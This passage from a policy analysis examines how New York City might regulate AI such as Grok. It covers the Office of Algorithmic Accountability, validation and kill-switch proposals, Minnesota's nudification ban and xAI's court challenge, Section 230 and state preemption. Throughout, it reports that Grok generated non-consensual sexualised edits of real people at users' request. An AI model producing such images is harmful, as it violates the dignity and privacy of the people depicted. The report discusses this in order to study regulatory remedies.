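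De La Rosa also said the city should advance the Office of Algorithmic Accountability as a form of oversight, according to EFE's report in Calibre800. The Council approved the office 48 to 0 on 25 November 2025, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), which still lists the bill as awaiting the mayor's action. Under the city charter, however, a bill that the mayor neither signs nor vetoes within 30 days becomes law, as six other bills did on 21 November 2026. The office therefore very probably exists in law, but it may not have staff.

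The office oversees city agencies. It assesses the risks of algorithmic tools before agencies use them, takes complaints from the public about the city's tools, and carries out corrective action. City & State (2025) reported that the office would also make rules for how agencies buy AI. A companion bill from Menin required the office to set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public, according to the New York City Council.

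The office could therefore examine Grok if a city department wanted to buy it, and SpaceXAI would have to satisfy the office to win the contract. The office has no authority over Grok when New Yorkers use it on their own phones, which is where the problem with sexualised pictures arises.

The office's power may be modest even within city government. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil rights group, objected that an early draft gave the office only an advisory role. He asked for it to have the power to penalise agencies and to subpoena and test code, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Darío Maestro*. The final summary includes corrective action, so the Council seems to have met part of his objection.

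### The rest of Menin's package

Cattan describes four more of the proposals Menin published before the 5 October hearing. They address broader risks than Intro. 504 does, and some would apply directly to Grok.

| Proposal | Problem it could address | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party validation before a company markets, sells or deploys an AI system in the city | SpaceXAI decides for itself whether Grok is safe enough to release | Image abuse, if the validators test only for catastrophic risks |
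| A "kill switch" under human control | Loss of control over an AI system | Grok's pictures, since the company could already switch image editing off |
| A right for people harmed by AI to sue its developer in certain circumstances | Victims who want compensation | Victims who cannot afford a lawyer or do not know that the picture exists |
| Privacy, security and transparency rules for chatbots, which the city could enforce | The privacy questions that De La Rosa found unanswered | People whose photographs somebody else uploads, if the rules protect only users |

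Of the proposals, validation would change the most for SpaceXAI, because someone outside the company would have to approve Grok. Its value would depend on the tests, which could, for instance, measure the failure rate that nobody established at the hearing.

### Free speech and Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota has already banned AI "nudification", in which software adds a realistic "intimate part" that the original image did not show. The law, House File 1606, took effect on 1 August 2026 and protects private citizens as well as politicians. AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits over state AI rules, reports in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* that the penalty is $500,000 per violation, 200 times the maximum fine in Intro. 504. But a picture that puts someone in a bikini may not show an intimate part, so the law could miss many of the images that Grok made in January, and possibly Menin's.

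xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. As AI Challenge Watch lists them, both of its arguments rest on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content. Courts normally strike down such laws unless they are narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. It also argues that the law is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of legitimate speech along with the harmful kind. A company could point, for instance, to adults who agreed to the edit.

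Minnesota says it tailored the law narrowly to curb the spread of non-consensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The state has a good case that this purpose is important. Whether the law is narrow enough is more open to dispute, because that depends on which harmless pictures it also covers.

xAI asked the court to suspend the law while the case went on, and failed twice. On 31 July the judge refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On 4 September the judge refused a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted longer, mainly because of the same delay. The judge also found no irreparable harm to xAI and wrote that the balance between the two sides "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On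 Image 'Nudification'* reported. Minnesota can therefore fine companies while the lawsuit proceeds, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI filed its appeal the same day.

The ruling gives New York little assurance that a ban of this kind is constitutional, because the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. xAI lost largely because it was slow to sue. If the Council passed a similar law, the company could remove that objection by suing the next day.

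Intro. 504 would be harder to defend than Minnesota's law because the bill's summary is not limited to sexual pictures. It could cover an AI video of the mayor asleep in a meeting, and American courts strongly protect mockery of politicians. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a well-known preacher that no reasonable reader would have taken as fact.

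In 2024 the city's Campaign Finance Board warned the Council that similar state laws faced First Amendment challenges and that Menin's draft of Intro. 293 might too, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 293* (2024). The bill would have banned sharing, within 60 days of an election, manipulated media that falsely depicted local candidates. It was at least limited to false depictions near an election, whereas Intro. 504 would apply all year. A bill against sexual edits of any real person without consent would protect far more New Yorkers and restrict much less political speech.

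### Platform immunity

A company could also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided, and it overrides conflicting state and local laws. If a user makes a fake nude with other software and posts it on X, X has a strong defence against a city law that would hold it liable for the post.

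SpaceXAI would have a weaker defence under Section 230 for pictures that Grok generates than for copies that users repost. The law counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing material as a provider of it, and Grok produces the picture from a user's short request. SpaceXAI could still argue that the user determined the content, as it has in Asato's case.

Local rules on removing posts are legally riskier than rules on generating images. In August 2025 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 overrode a state law, challenged by X Corp. and others, that required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes.

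The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not require developers to stop their software from making the images.

### New York State's AI safety law

New York City gets its power to make laws from the state, and a local law may not conflict with state law. Courts can also strike down a local law if the state meant to regulate the whole subject itself. These limits give an AI company an argument against the Council that xAI could not use against Minnesota, because Minnesota is a state.

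Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it through a bill from Senator Andrew Gounardes. From 1 January 2027, large developers of frontier (the most capable) models must write, follow and publish a safety plan, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. Like the framework SpaceXAI already publishes, the act is mainly about catastrophic harm, so it does not fill the gap on sexualised pictures.

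Menin's validation bill is the most vulnerable to a challenge on this ground. A developer could argue that the state chose to require published plans, and that a city cannot add a separate approval before release. California avoided that dispute by expressly barring its cities from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Without such a clause, a New York court would have to infer what the state legislature intended. The city could fairly reply that a local rule that demands more than state law does not automatically conflict with it.

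A city bill on image edits that undress people would overlap much less with the RAISE Act, but it would still have to fit with state laws on intimate images. The Council does not always fit its bills with other laws well. Camarda (2026), in *Reinvent Albany Testimony on NYC Council Bills Regulating AI and Prediction Markets*, supported the aim of Menin's bill on AI in political advertising but told members to take better account of existing law.

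### The federal position and the voluntary agreement

Congress could override state and city AI rules by passing a law that reserved AI regulation for the federal government. In October 2026, a House Democrat instead published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Both were only proposals, and Democrats did not control Congress.

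President Trump has tried to limit local regulation by other means. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a city law by itself, but this one makes a federal lawsuit more likely if the Council passes an ambitious law.

The administration's alternative is for companies to regulate themselves. Calibre800's report on the hearing links to a 29 September 2026 story from the news site Latinus about AI companies signing a self-regulation agreement in the race with China. The reports on SpaceXAI's testimony do not name the signatories, so it is unclear from them whether SpaceXAI signed.

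The company's signature would make little legal difference in New York, because a voluntary agreement does not override a local law and the Council cannot enforce promises a company made to the president. Members could still have used the agreement at the hearing to ask Castillo Madrid which commitments her company had accepted and who would check them.

### Consumer protection

The city can act without a new AI law. Its consumer protection law, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces, already forbids deceptive practices in the sale of goods and services. SpaceXAI sells Grok subscriptions to New Yorkers. If it misdescribes Grok's safeguards to them, the city could sue over those statements, much as Oregon has done under state law. A city can take xAI to court, as Baltimore did in March.

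This route avoids much of the legal trouble a new ban would face. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover what a company writes about its own product. But the city would need a claim specific enough to test, and "focused on safety" is too vague. The company's November statement about refusing explicit images of real people is more promising, because investigators could compare it with the company's instructions to Grok and its test results.

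Council member Julie Won's Intro. 919, introduced on 20 May 2026, would create an office of artificial intelligence oversight within the consumer department that could handle such cases. The office would take complaints about AI that breaks consumer protection law and recommend enforcement, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). Unlike the Office of Algorithmic Accountability, it would deal with private companies. The proposal fits the dispute over Grok's "strict controls" better than a kill switch does. Its main weakness is that consumer law protects people who buy or use a product, and the person in a non-consensual picture may never have used Grok.
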